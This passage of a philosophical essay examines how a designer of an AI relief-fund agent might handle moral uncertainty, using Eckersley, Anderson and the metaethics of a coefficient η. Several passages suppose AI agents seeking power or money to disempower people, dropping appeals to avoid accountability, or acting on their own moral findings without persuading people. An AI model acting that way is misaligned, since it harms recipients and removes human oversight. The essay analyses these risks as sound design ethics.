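Even a designer who works alone may be unsure which principle is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. In the choice between $600 for A and $900 for B, the designer might give a 60% probability to the theory that people should keep what they produce and 40% to the priority view. Paying B is 1 unit better under the first theory, but paying A is 10 units better under the priority view.

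| Approach | Who gets the money | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most probable theory | B | A theory |
| Average the theories' scores | A, by 3.4 units | An exchange rate between theories |
| Act only if one option leads by 30 percentage points, otherwise ask | Nobody until a person decides | The required lead, and what happens meanwhile |

Acting on the most probable theory is simple, but it ignores how much is at stake. B would still get the money even if paying A were a million units better on the priority view.

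Averaging takes the stakes into account only if the theories use the same units. If the designer divides the priority view's scores by 10, paying B scores 0.2 higher, and neither theory determines which scale is right. One solution is to rescale the scores so that each theory's best and worst options differ by 1. But when there are only two options, this always favours the more probable theory, so the stakes again make no difference.

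Eckersley prefers to leave the objective uncertain. He argues that no consensus exists on which principle to accept, so committing a system to one of them would be irresponsible. His case against giving a powerful system a single utility function, or objective function, runs as follows:

1. A utility function ranks all outcomes from best to worst.
2. Ethicists have proved that no such ranking can satisfy several principles that most people find compelling.
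3. A system that maximises a utility function will therefore violate at least one of these principles, and with high stakes the results could be terrible.

The proofs behind the second premise concern populations of different sizes. For example, a formula that adds up everyone's welfare ranks a huge population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. A fund with a fixed list of recipients doesn't face that choice, and the curved functions meet all of Moulin's conditions together. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts are likely between other goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. His argument is therefore strongest for systems whose choices affect who will exist, and weaker for a relief fund.

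He also proves that the uncertainty cannot fall below a minimum. In the cycle from the vote, need ranks above an equal split, an equal split above contribution, and contribution above need. Any consistent ranking makes at least one of these claims false, so their chances of being false add up to at least 100%, and at least one claim must have a chance of a third or more. With *n* claims in the cycle, the minimum is 1/*n*. If the system instead leaves some comparisons undecided, it must leave at least two undecided, because the other comparisons would settle a single undecided one.

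An uncertain agent still has to act. Eckersley suggests asking a person, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. If A's rent is due on Friday and the agent is still waiting for a person's answer on Monday, the effect on A is the same as if the agent had decided against them.

He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The first claim is plausible because other people might obstruct the objective, but the second seems less secure. Money helps an agent meet needs, pay equal shares and reward work, so an agent unsure which of these matters still has a reason to acquire more money. Uncertainty gives an agent good reason to consult people, but a designer would need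 separate limits on how much the agent may control.

### A fair payment from an agent nobody can question

All these arguments are about who should get how much. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, holds that equality is mainly a relationship between people. Two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions to the other by principles the other can accept. Inequality in this sense includes having to live at someone else's mercy.

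Applied to a relief fund, her view leads to this argument:

1. Justice requires that nobody live at the mercy of another's will.
2. People who depend on an agent for their rent, and cannot question or change its decisions, live at the mercy of the agent or whoever controls it.
3. Such an agent can therefore wrong them even if it pays exactly the right amount.

Anderson mainly criticises luck egalitarianism, which Arneson (1999), a defender, describes as the aim of removing the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Applying it requires judging who is to blame for their own hardship. Anderson finds these judgements disrespectful and points out that they reward people for presenting themselves as helpless. The language models that paid more when hardship had an outside cause made judgements of this kind and gave applicants the same incentive.

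A donor could object that private charities have never had to answer to the people they help. This objection is fair for a small fund among many, but much weaker if one agent controls most of the aid in a district, because people who disagree with it have nowhere else to go. The second premise therefore depends on the alternatives people have, as well as on how the agent makes decisions.

Relationships are not all that matters, however. Course notes from Pomona College raise the question of how Anderson's theory would cover people who cannot live as social equals even with health care, such as some people with terminal illnesses. The notes suggest humanitarian reasons to care for them that have nothing to do with equality. A patient in pain needs morphine whether or not the supplier is accountable, and an appeals procedure does not make up for a payment too small to live on.

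Anderson's objection justifies an extra requirement. A designer could try to meet it by adding a term for accountability to the objective, but the agent would then have a reason to drop appeals whenever the money they cost could relieve enough need. It is better to give recipients a right to reasons and to an appeal, which the agent cannot trade away, and to name a person or organisation that must answer them. Publishing η lets recipients check the calculation, but they also need a way to get η changed. Accountability is especially hard to secure with a machine that owns itself, because there may be nobody with a duty to reply.

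### Whether a coefficient is a fact or a choice

A metaethical realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. An anti-realist denies this, and usually holds that moral claims express or depend on people's attitudes. The two can agree about a number such as the US government's η of 1.4, an estimate of how people value money, but they disagree about the extra weight that the priority view gives to the worse off.

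A realist treats that weight as an estimate of a moral fact, and the estimate can be wrong, just as an estimate of a distance can. Eckersley points out that this would justify attaching probabilities to rankings, because there would be a correct ranking that we don't know. For an anti-realist, the weight records a commitment. This fits the economist Abram Bergson's account of a social welfare function, which *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* describes as having a form "freely chosen" according to one's ethical or political values.

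A moral realist and an anti-realist could write the same program, test it on the same cases and revise it after complaints, but they would treat a survey differently. Suppose 100 people each state the η they think right, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1. A realist may treat the answers as independent readings of one true value. The average then has a standard error of 0.1, and asking 10,000 people would cut it to 0.01, though a larger survey won't remove a bias that everybody shares. An anti-realist has no reason to expect the answers to converge on anything. On this view, the standard deviation measures how much people's values differ. It would stay about the same in a larger survey, so people would still need a fair way to compromise.

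Realists and anti-realists also differ on whether an agent could find the answer on its own. Eckersley mentions that a very capable agent might do research to settle a comparison it is unsure about. For a realist, this research could reveal that most people are wrong about how much need should count. The designer would then have to decide whether the agent may act on its discovery, and a realist who takes Anderson's objection seriously would still require the agent to persuade people first. For most anti-realists, the research could only show people what their own values imply or where those values conflict.

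Neither realism nor anti-realism gives a good reason to make the coefficient permanent. A realist has to allow that the number may be wrong. An anti-realist might want to bind later generations to today's values, but if those generations chose a different number, most anti-realists could object only by appealing to values those generations no longer shared.
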